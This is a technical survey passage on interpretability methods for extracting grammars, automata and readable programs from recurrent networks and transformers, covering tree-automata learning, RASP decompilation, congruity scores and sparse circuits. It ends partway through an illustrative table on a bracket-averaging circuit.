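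Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, had the user tell the learner in advance which symbols open a nested part, which close one, and which do neither. Languages that fit such a division are called visibly pushdown languages. They include aⁿbⁿ and balanced brackets but not palindromes, as two members of the team, Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021), noted in an online discussion of the paper. In the palindrome abba, the first a would have to open a nested part and the last a close it. Jia and Tan (2024), in *V-Star*, showed that a learner can infer the division from sample inputs, such as XML documents, but they were learning the input formats of ordinary programs.

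For this method, a string is balanced if each opening symbol has a matching closing symbol of any kind. For example, ([)] is balanced, with ( matched to ] and [ matched to ). Once the division into opening and closing symbols is known, every balanced string corresponds to a tree. The empty string is a leaf. Each opening bracket is a node whose left branch holds the contents of the pair and whose right branch holds the matching closing bracket and the rest of the string. In the tree for aabb, the first a is at the top, the inner ab is on its left, and the last b is on its right.

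A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves and gives each node a state that depends on the node's symbol and the states of its branches. For balanced brackets, two states are enough apart from a dead state:

- a leaf is in state 1
- a closing bracket is in state 2 if the tree below it is in state 1
- an opening bracket is in state 1 if its left branch is in state 1 and its right branch is in state 2

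The automaton accepts a tree if its top node is in state 1. These rules translate directly into the grammar "S becomes aSbS, or nothing". Two states are enough at any depth because the tree already records which brackets match.

Barbot and colleagues could therefore use an existing extension of L* to trees. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, describe the procedure, which in outline is:

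1. Build a table whose rows are trees and whose columns are larger trees with a gap for the row's tree.
2. To fill in an entry, put the tree into the gap. If the result corresponds to a balanced string, run that string through the network. Otherwise write "reject" without running the network.
3. Treat rows with identical entries as one state, and propose a tree automaton.
4. Search for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, using random strings and a directed search over the network's hidden states. If there is one, add it to the table and repeat.
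5. If the search finds nothing, convert the tree automaton into a grammar.

Barbot and colleagues tested this method on recurrent networks from earlier papers and described the results as good but preliminary. They had not compared it with algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata without using trees. Bollig thought those algorithms might need fewer queries for some languages.

### What the tree method leaves out

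Because of step 2, the grammar rejects every unbalanced string, even if the network accepts it. Da Silva and Yovine measured how much of the network's behaviour this can hide. They replaced the search in step 4 with tests on random trees, using the earlier formula for the number of samples, so their version works on any network that accepts or rejects strings, including transformers. Whenever the original method would have written "reject" for an unbalanced string, they ran the string through the network and recorded its answer. In a second version, they also put these answers into the table, so the tree automaton also describes the network's behaviour on unbalanced strings.

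| Target | Rules in the original method's grammar | Unbalanced tests accepted, original method | Unbalanced tests accepted, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visibly pushdown languages | 1 to 7 | 0 of 24,228 | 0 of 24,228 |
| Every string | 3 | 684 of 684 | 33,478 of 33,478 |
| Balanced strings, with or without one extra closing bracket in front | 2 | 134 of 708 | 1,777 of 8,576 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | 2 | 33 of 78 | 9,535 of 12,001 |

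For the target that accepts every string, the original method returned a three-rule grammar of balanced strings. For the transformer, the only neural network among the targets, it returned exactly the two-rule grammar of the training language after only 136 queries, even though the transformer also accepted many unbalanced strings, some with too many opening brackets and others with too many closing ones.

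The learner's progress determines which trees it tests, and several trees can produce the same string, so 9,535 out of 12,001 is not an error rate. But if the network accepts even one unbalanced string, its language differs from the grammar's. The second version's tree automaton for the transformer had 53 states, compared with two for the original. The grammars from the two versions agreed completely on a sample of balanced strings, so testing only balanced strings would not have revealed the problem.

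There is little evidence from neural networks. The trees for one transformer were at most five levels deep, and the only other network tested, a transformer that reads from left to right, rejected every non-empty string in the sample.

### Counters and continuous stacks

A recurrent network can handle brackets without anything that resembles a grammar. With one kind of bracket, it only has to count the unclosed ones. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) found that small LSTMs learn the language of balanced brackets of one kind by behaving like a simple counter machine. The LSTMs also learned "shuffles", in which each kind of bracket must balance separately but different kinds may cross. The string ([)], for example, is in the shuffle of round and square brackets but isn't properly nested.

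Two counters can recognise that shuffle, but no context-free grammar can generate it. A small context-free grammar can generate properly nested brackets of two kinds, but a network that only counts how many brackets of each kind are open can't recognise them, because ([ and [( give the same counts and need different closing brackets next.

A network that only counts brackets can pass a badly chosen test of nesting. Suppose it has to supply the bracket that completes `([()]`. Two round brackets have opened and only one has closed, so the answer is a round bracket, whatever order the brackets came in. Yellin and Weiss report that Yu, Vu and Kuhn raised this objection to an earlier study in which LSTMs had predicted closing brackets almost perfectly.

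Other tests have been less favourable. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (Sennhauser and Berwick, 2018) tested whether LSTMs could complete strings with two kinds of brackets. According to Yellin and Weiss, the number of hidden units needed to keep errors within 5% grew exponentially with the depth of nesting or the distance between matching brackets. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the LSTMs had learned a statistical approximation to the rule for matching brackets. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (Bernardy, 2018) tested several recurrent networks on deeper nesting than they had seen in training, and found them much better than chance but far from reliable. In experiments by Mali, Ororbia and colleagues, a modified LSTM imitated counter machines, but no network without external memory could recognise nested brackets of two kinds.

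A recurrent network can also count by scaling its hidden state down and up instead of subtracting and adding one. In the 1990s, Janet Wiles, Alan Blair, Mikael Bodén and others analysed small recurrent networks trained on aⁿbⁿ. They found networks whose hidden state contracted towards one point on each a and expanded away from another on each b. In the simplest version, a hidden value starts at 1, halves on each a and doubles on each b. After aaa it is 1/8, and three b's bring it back to 1. The values get closer together as the count rises, so any division into cells of equal size eventually puts different counts into the same cell.

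For two kinds of brackets, the hidden value must also record their order. A stack stored as a base-4 fraction, as in Siegelmann's proof, can do this. If the digit 1 stands for one kind of bracket and 3 for the other, stacks with 1 on top have values between 1/4 and 1/2, and stacks with 3 on top have values between 3/4 and 1. Each range contains a smaller copy of the whole arrangement, so the possible values form a fractal. Reading the next item means zooming in on one of the copies, which also magnifies errors. In the halving and doubling example, an error of 0.001 after ten a's grows to about 1 after ten b's, which is as large as the correct value.

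Networks with an external stack avoid this. In the early 1990s, Guo-Zheng Sun, C. Lee Giles and others developed the "neural network pushdown automaton", a recurrent network attached to a separate stack. The network reads the top item as an extra input and can add or remove an item after each symbol. They extracted pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack, from the trained networks. Because the stack is explicit, extraction only has to find the states of the recurrent network that controls it. Yellin and Weiss point out that the technique depends on this architecture and doesn't carry over to ordinary recurrent networks.

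### When the grammar describes the network

An ordinary recurrent network with finite precision can't recognise balanced brackets nested to any depth, but a grammar may still be the best description of the network. Yellin and Weiss cite a proof that 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m hidden units are enough for k kinds of bracket nested at most m deep. For two kinds and ten levels, this is 20 units. The smallest finite automaton for the same strings needs a state for every list of unclosed brackets, so it has 2,047 states plus a dead state. At 20 levels, the network needs 40 units and the automaton more than two million states. A four-rule grammar with the added condition "at most 20 levels" describes the same strings exactly and is far shorter than the automaton.

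A context-free grammar therefore describes a network if it predicts the network's output up to a stated nesting depth, both on balanced strings and on strings that should be rejected. The tests should include crossed brackets such as ([)], which a network with a separate counter for each kind of bracket would wrongly accept. They should also increase the depth until the network fails, which Abudy and colleagues' tests on short strings could not do.

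Showing that the network also works like a stack would require changing the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the most recent unclosed bracket. After ([, this change should make the network predict a round closing bracket instead of a square one, without affecting which closing bracket it predicts after that.

Neither extraction method makes all of these checks. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm discards departures from the repeating pattern as noise, and it cannot express a maximum depth. The tree method of Barbot and colleagues can run strings with crossed brackets through the network, but it rejects any string with an unmatched bracket without running it through the network.

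## Can a trained network be turned into a readable program?

A short program often describes a transformer more naturally than a table of states does, because a transformer has no hidden state to carry from one symbol to the next. Researchers have extracted such programs from small transformers and small recurrent networks.

### Shortcuts through an automaton

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines how a transformer with few layers can imitate an automaton on a long string. A transformer that used one layer per letter would need 100 layers for 100 letters. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

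One kind of shortcut works for every automaton. Each letter defines a function from states to states, and a transformer can combine these functions in pairs. In the automaton for Tomita 4, the letter b takes state 0 to 1, state 1 to 2, and state 2 to the dead state. The pair bb therefore takes state 0 to 2, and states 1 and 2 to the dead state. The network can then combine pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on, covering 128 letters in seven rounds. Its intermediate results are functions for pieces of the string, not the states that the automaton passes through.

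Some automata allow much shallower shortcuts. Parity, for example, needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the feed-forward network converts the total into "odd" or "even". Liu and colleagues proved that a large class of automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the string. The exceptions are automata whose transitions can rearrange the states in very complicated ways, such as every possible reordering of five objects. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, transformers of reasonable size have no fixed-depth shortcut for these.

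Transformers learn shortcuts in practice. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind.

The shortcuts failed on other kinds of strings. Accuracy on parity fell when the strings were longer than in training or contained an unusual number of 1s. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings have between 35 and 65 1s, so a network that counts them has almost no training examples with a total of 80. An LSTM stayed perfectly accurate in the same tests, presumably because it only has to store one bit and flip it at each 1. Transformers also stayed accurate when Liu and colleagues trained them to output the state after each symbol and to give more weight to recent positions.

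### Running L* on a transformer

L* works with any network that gives an answer for each string. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied Weiss and colleagues' version to one-layer transformers. They used the vector from which the transformer computes its final output in place of a recurrent hidden state. They extracted Moore machines, automata that give each state a label from any finite set instead of just "accept" or "reject".

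They trained three transformers per language on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols to predict the automaton's state after each symbol. The table shows results for the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with the transformer | Runs that gave the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| 01 repeated | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
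| Odd number of 1s | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s, trained on valid strings only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with 1, trained on valid strings only | 42% | 100% | 0 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. But it can also return the correct machine when the transformer has not, as it did with the parity networks. These networks were right for only about the first 17 symbols on average. In two runs, the search found no conflict and stopped within a quarter of a second. It returned the correct two-state machine, even though the average agreement with the networks on long strings was no better than chance. In the third run, it reached the 30-second limit and returned a large machine.

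In the last two rows of the table, the method works well on networks that learned the wrong language. Valid strings never enter a dead state, so a transformer trained only on valid strings doesn't learn that the state exists. For "only 1s", removing the dead state leaves a one-state machine that accepts everything. The transformers were wrong at every position tested, and the extracted machine matched their output each time. The method was less successful on transformers trained only on valid strings of brackets nested up to two deep. All three extractions ran out of time, and the extracted machines matched the networks at just 62% of positions.

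*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) first approximates the transformer with a continuous-state automaton, then applies L* to that automaton. Adriaensen and Maene report that the intermediate automaton is a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer, and object that any states found this way belong to that network rather than to the transformer. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the state transitions as a simulation, not a true picture of how transformers process formal languages.

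### A programming language for transformers

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. "Select" and "aggregate" correspond to attention. Each position selects other positions and receives an average of the information there. "Element-wise" operations correspond to the feed-forward network. In simplified notation, a RASP program for Tomita 4 needs three lines:

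1. x, y = the letter one place back, the letter two places back
2. flag = 1 if the current letter, x and y are all b, otherwise 0
3. accept if the average of flag over all positions so far is 0

Line 1 selects and aggregates twice, line 2 is element-wise, and line 3 aggregates over every position and then tests the result. On abbba, the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
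| Letter | a | b | b | b | a |
| x | none | a | b | b | b |
| y | none | none | a | b | b |
| flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The final average is above zero, so the program rejects the string. The same three lines apply to strings of any length.

Researchers first worked in the opposite direction, from program to network. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. The program behind each compiled network is therefore known, and several groups have tried to recover it from the weights. This is easier than extracting a program from an ordinary network because the compiled weights were built to mirror one.

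In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen instead train modified transformers that use discrete values and discrete attention, and that keep the output of each attention head separate rather than adding everything together. One can then read a program off the trained network, much as one can read an automaton off a recurrent network designed to have discrete states. The Discrete Transformer (2026) follows the same approach.

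For recurrent networks, Michaud and colleagues built MIPS, the pipeline that solved 32 of 62 tasks. It has four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network on the task.
2. Use an "integer autoencoder" to translate the hidden states into integers, which turns the network into a finite-state machine.
3. Search for Boolean or integer formulas that reproduce the machine's transitions and outputs.
4. Write the formulas as Python code.

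The third step makes the result a program instead of a table. In binary addition, for example, the table for the carry bit has eight rows, one for each combination of two input bits and the old carry. A single formula can replace all eight rows: the new carry is 1 if at least two of these three bits are 1. An integer formula such as "new total = old total + input" also covers totals that a finite table would leave out.

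### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for transformers trained in the usual way. They first translate the whole network into D-RASP, their own version of RASP, which computes weighted averages exactly as a transformer's attention does.

The translation relies on the fact that a transformer builds its vectors by addition. At the input, each position's vector is the sum of a vector for its letter and a vector for its position. Attention scores a pair of positions by multiplying their two vectors together, with a table of weights in between. The product of two sums splits into four terms:

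score = (letter, letter) + (letter, position) + (position, letter) + (position, position)

Each term is a separate select operation with its own table. With 26 letters, the first table is 26 by 26 and shows how strongly each letter attends to each other letter. It has this size whether the network's vectors contain 16 numbers or 256, so a person can read it without knowing what the numbers in the vectors mean. The output of attention splits similarly into an average of letters and an average of positions, which become new variables for the next layer.

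Layer normalisation prevents this splitting. Before each step, it divides every vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on all the terms together. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing this divisor with a fixed number has a negligible effect on the network's behaviour. They prove that if this "linear layer norm" assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the network.

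This is exact equivalence, but the program is usually far too long to read. Every variable can pair up with every other variable in each attention head, and every layer multiplies the number of variables. For a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, their formula for the program's length gives:

| Layer | Variables at the start | Attention lines | Feed-forward lines |
|---|---|---|---|
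| 1 | 2 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,680 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,008,000 | 10,000 |

The output step adds 20,002 lines, for a total of 16,201,616. With vectors of 256 numbers and GPT-2's usual proportions, this network's layers contain only about three million weights. The exact program therefore has more lines than the network has weights, and most of them contain their own table.

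### From 16,201,616 lines to three

Huang and colleagues shorten the program with a sparsity penalty. Each connection gets an adjustable gate, and training sets the gates to minimise

(difference from the original network's output) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)

The original network's weights stay fixed throughout. The penalty counts connections, so unlike an L1 penalty it doesn't favour small weights over large ones. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal, so the connection no longer carries information about the string. Repeating the process with different values of λ shows how agreement with the network falls as the program gets shorter.

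They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole components, such as two attention heads. They then split the remaining connections into paths, prune those, and finally prune the individual terms of the attention scores. They also learn the fixed numbers for layer normalisation during this process.

Next, they try to replace each remaining table or element-wise function with a simple "primitive" from a library, such as "same letter", "previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive fits a table, they apply an L1 penalty and then a penalty on each entry's distance from the nearest whole number, which removes detail that doesn't affect the output.

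One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, whose exact program has 56 lines, and the four-layer one with 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to essentially the same three lines:

1. share = the average of the letters at all positions so far
2. score = the share of each letter, ignoring special markers
3. prediction = the scores converted into probabilities

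The string bacaba takes up eight positions, including one marker at the start and another where the answer should come. The shares are 3/8 for a, 2/8 for b and 1/8 for c, so a gets the highest score. The library multiplies the scores by 10,000, which gives a 3,750 and b 2,500, and the conversion to probabilities then puts practically all the weight on a.

With exact arithmetic, this program is correct for any string with a single most frequent letter, whatever its length. On strings of 101 to 150 letters, the one-layer network was right 98.4% of the time and the four-layer network 99.7%. The final program was right on about 100% of test strings and agreed with the one-layer network on 99%, so, like the automata that Giles and colleagues extracted, it seems to have left out some of the network's mistakes.

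### What other programs look like

The program for copying a string without repeated symbols uses attention twice. Each position first fetches the symbol before it. The network then finds the position whose preceding symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol at that position. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it finds the 6, because 23 comes before it, and writes 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models. Here the pipeline recovered it automatically, with a primitive for every operation.

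This example also shows why a program can be more useful than a circuit. The relevant symbol may be anywhere in the string, so an ordinary circuit would need a connection from the output to every earlier position and would work only for strings of one length. The program expresses all these connections with one select operation.

For brackets nested at most four deep, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, the program has four lines. It averages the symbols so far and applies three rules:

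- a may come next if fewer than four brackets are open
- b may come next if at least one bracket is open
- the string may end if no brackets are open

Averages alone don't show how many brackets are open, because they depend on the string's length. The network therefore compares them with the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. After the marker and aab, the shares of a, b and the marker are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The share of a exceeds the share of b by one marker's share, so one bracket is open. The smallest automaton for this language needs five states and a dead state, but the network recalculates the depth at every position instead of moving between states. Since the marker's share shrinks as the string gets longer, a network with finite precision can't use this method on arbitrarily long strings.

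The three rules are partly a human interpretation. No primitive matched the feed-forward step, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from its outputs on sample inputs. Unmatched operations were common across their published programs, where primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of output tables and 19% of feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from plots.

### Which networks could be decompiled

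Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. If they are right, networks that generalise well to longer inputs might contain such programs. Huang and colleagues tested this by training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and evaluating them on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if a program agreed with the network on at least 90% of strings.

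Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had networks that generalised, and the method decompiled such networks for all eight. It failed on the other three: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a network that generalised, and the method succeeded on nine of those. It also failed on the three languages without length generalisation: Tomita 3, 5 and 6.

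The method failed on five networks that generalised, including the one trained on Tomita 4. That network was 100% accurate up to 150 symbols, and the language has the three-line program above, but a fixed number couldn't replace the divisor in the network's layer normalisation. The method failed on brackets nested three deep for the same reason, although it succeeded at depths two, four and twelve. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't show that a network has no short program.

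Another failure was the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. According to theory, no program in C-RASP can recognise this language. Researchers have linked C-RASP, a related version of RASP, to length generalisation, yet the network appeared to generalise perfectly. Huang and colleagues suggest their test strings may have been too easy, since other researchers have found that transformers struggle with this language on harder strings.

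### How strong the link to length generalisation is

The 90% criterion is demanding in that the program must match the network at every position where the network was trained, so a program that gets one symbol wrong in a copied string of 75 symbols fails on that string. But the criterion doesn't limit the program's length, and it tests only random strings of up to 150 symbols.

For formal languages, the test strings are all valid. The program extracted for Tomita 1, the language of strings with only 1s, ignores its input and always predicts that the next symbol is a 1 or the end of the string. That is right for every valid string, but the test doesn't measure what the network does after a 0.

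Some programs also lose fidelity when primitives replace the learned operations. Agreement fell from 94% to 86% in one program for counting from one number to another, and from 92% to 80% in a program that solves three interleaved majority votes. These are exceptions, and average agreement over all decompiled models was 95% after the final step.

Repeating the training with different random seeds gives a less tidy picture than the main results. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks:

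| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The method decompiled two networks that didn't generalise on the interleaved votes, and failed to decompile three that did generalise on copying strings without repeated pairs. Networks that generalise tend to be the ones the method can decompile, but neither property guarantees the other. The different programs for one task may also each correctly describe a different network, since networks can solve the same task in different ways.

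Part of this variation could come from the pruning itself. To check, Huang and colleagues pruned each of 21 decompiled networks several times with different penalties. For ten of them, every run that kept agreement above 90% gave the same program. For 17, each run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program.

They also examined whether erratic behaviour on long strings is the only reason some networks can't be decompiled. They took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on strings of up to 50 symbols but failed on long strings, and looked for programs that only had to match them up to 50 symbols. This worked for three of the six. For the other three, agreement was still close to zero once fixed numbers replaced the divisors in layer normalisation. So a network can apparently be almost perfect on the shorter strings without having a program for them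 that the method can find.

### The researchers' replies

In their appendix, Huang and colleagues answer the likely objection that their method only works on some networks. They argue that a network that fails on longer strings probably relies on heuristics that no short program can express, so failing to decompile it reveals something about transformers and isn't a fault of the method. They found some independent support for this when they pruned the failed networks without changing layer normalisation, since most still needed a large share of their connections.

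But this reply makes the conjecture hard to refute. Failure to decompile a network that doesn't generalise supports the conjecture, and failure to decompile one that does may be due to layer normalisation. Counterevidence would be a network that generalises but provably has no short program, and this method can't provide one.

Another objection is that the networks are small and each was trained on a single task. None had more than four layers or vectors of more than 256 numbers, and they encoded positions the way GPT-2 does, which most current language models don't. Huang and colleagues say they chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it, and note that many of the extracted programs don't use positions at all. They think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, which has to learn grammar and facts about the world, but that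 a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks. They see induction heads as a sign of this. They haven't tested the method on language models. Some other researchers instead train transformers with sparse weights so that the circuits are small from the start.

### When two programs count as the same

To count different programs, we need a way to tell when two of them are really different. Huang and colleagues decompiled two sets of weights from the same architecture, both trained to copy strings without repeated pairs. In one program, a feed-forward step combines the current symbol and the two before it into a single variable, with an entry for every possible triple. The other program uses only attention. The programs differ line by line, but arguably both find the same earlier context and copy what follows it.

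Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. No one can check every network, so they estimate equivalence with a score called "congruity":

1. For each of the two networks, create variants by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
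2. Compare the internal vectors of all these networks. Two networks count as similar if a linear transformation can convert the vectors of one into those of the other.
3. Check how often each network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network's.

If the two networks share an interpretation, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, giving a congruity of 1. Congruity is 0 if their own variants are always closer.

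Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks with known programs. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two rely on counting. They generated 100 transformers for each program. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, so two programs can be partly the same by this measure.

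They also compared how language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this task and models in the Pythia family use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The comparison relied on those earlier studies to identify which components could be changed safely. Congruity also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so someone still has to extract a program from at least one of the networks.

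## How much does sparsity help outside small formal languages?

For most networks that work with images, computer code or English, nobody knows the rules behind the training data, so researchers can't check an extracted description against them. They have tried to make these networks easier to describe by making some part of them sparse. The sparse part can be a narrow channel inside the network, the weights, or a code for the activations that a second network learns after the first is trained.

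### Sparse messages and the laws of physics

Physics simulations are a useful intermediate case because the inputs are continuous numbers but the correct law is known. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight interacting particles. For every pair of particles, the network computes a list of numbers called a message. It then adds up the messages each particle receives and predicts that particle's acceleration from the total. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and the total divided by its mass gives its acceleration. The training data contained accelerations but no forces.

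The network can make perfect predictions even if its messages aren't forces. If the force along one axis is F, the network could send the message (F + u, u), where u is any irrelevant quantity, and later subtract the total of the second numbers from the total of the first. Neither number would look like a force. A message of 100 numbers is more than large enough for this.

If a message has only as many numbers as the force has components, each number must be a fixed weighted sum of those components, plus a constant. The network has to turn the sum of any two messages into the sum of the two forces, so the conversion from message to force must be linear, apart from a constant. Because the message and the force are lists of equal length and the conversion can produce every force, it can also be reversed to give the message from the force.

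Cranmer and colleagues compared messages of 100 numbers, messages of exactly the right size, and messages of 100 numbers with an L1 penalty on their values. They then tested how well the true force components predicted the message components that varied most. In the table, 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no relation:

| Force, in three dimensions | 100 numbers | 3 numbers | 100 numbers with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
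| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

The advantage of the L1 penalty is that the researcher doesn't need to know the right message size beforehand. It worked on three of these forces but failed completely on charged particles, in both two and three dimensions. Cranmer and colleagues say the L1 messages correlate best with the true forces, but this isn't true for charged particles.

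They then looked for a formula for the strongest message component by symbolic regression, in which a program repeatedly combines and mutates formulas and keeps those that are short and accurate. Such searches quickly become impractical as formulas grow. If two parts of a law each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, but a trained network lets the researcher fit each part separately. For springs in two dimensions, the search returned

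1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis and r is the total distance. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is one component of a spring force proportional to r − 1. The method recovered many of the other laws too, although it sometimes failed, especially when the messages weren't compact.

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known answer, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby. The L1 penalty left one informative number per message, and the resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. In a further test, they withheld the 20% of clumps in the densest surroundings:

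| Average error | Clumps used in training | Withheld clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fits the training data worse than the network but works much better outside that data. The automata that Giles and colleagues extracted similarly outperformed their networks on unseen strings. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction "using" a network, particularly because Cranmer and colleagues refitted the formula's constants to the data. They had also designed the network to assume that influences between pairs add up, so the method found the formulas but not the overall structure of the law.

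### Logic programs for images

In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) add a similar bottleneck to image classifiers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It spreads information about an object over many units, so there is usually no single unit for "bed" or "window" that a rule could use.

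They therefore added a "sparse concept layer" and trained it with an L1 penalty, a second penalty that pushes each unit towards fully on or fully off, and a term that gives images of the same class similar codes. The rule-learning algorithm FOLD-SE-M then turns the on-off patterns into a logic program. A rule might classify an image as a bedroom if the unit for beds is on and the unit for desks is off. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the logic program tries its rules from top to bottom. To name a unit, the method takes the images that activate it most, finds where the network's attention falls in them, and compares those areas with human-labelled object outlines.

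The logic program makes the final decision, so it describes that step exactly. Padalkar and Gupta report that classification was 5.14% more accurate than with the standard vision transformer, so the rules can't be fully faithful to that transformer. A neural network still maps pixels to concepts, and a rule about beds is only as reliable as the unit that detects them.

### Transformers with almost no connections

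A sparse bottleneck simplifies one point in a network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made the whole network sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers of roughly GPT-2's design on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also tried penalising the number of nonzero weights instead of setting it directly, but this gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

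A small number of weights can still encode something complicated, so they tested whether the models were easier to understand. They wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a program, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze everything else at its average value. They counted a circuit as working if its loss was at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's nodes are single neurons or single numbers that a layer reads or writes, and its edges are nonzero weights.

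On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss on Python code. Freezing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. An attention head works by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and then copying a "value" from the positions that match best. The circuit uses one head:

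1. In the first layer, one neuron turns positive at any opening quotation mark. Another turns positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the current position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the circuit's nine edges. Gao and colleagues think one could have found such a mechanism by following the connections, without starting from a task. They also interpreted a circuit that tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a second head later uses that name to find the definition.

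### A circuit that averages instead of counting

The third circuit they interpreted decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. A pushdown automaton would keep track of the open brackets on its stack. The circuit does something cruder:

1. It marks each opening bracket.
2. An attention head that attends equally to every position computes the average of these marks.
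3. A second head compares the average with a threshold and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, the circuit would behave as follows (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Symbols | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
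| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two brackets, wrong |

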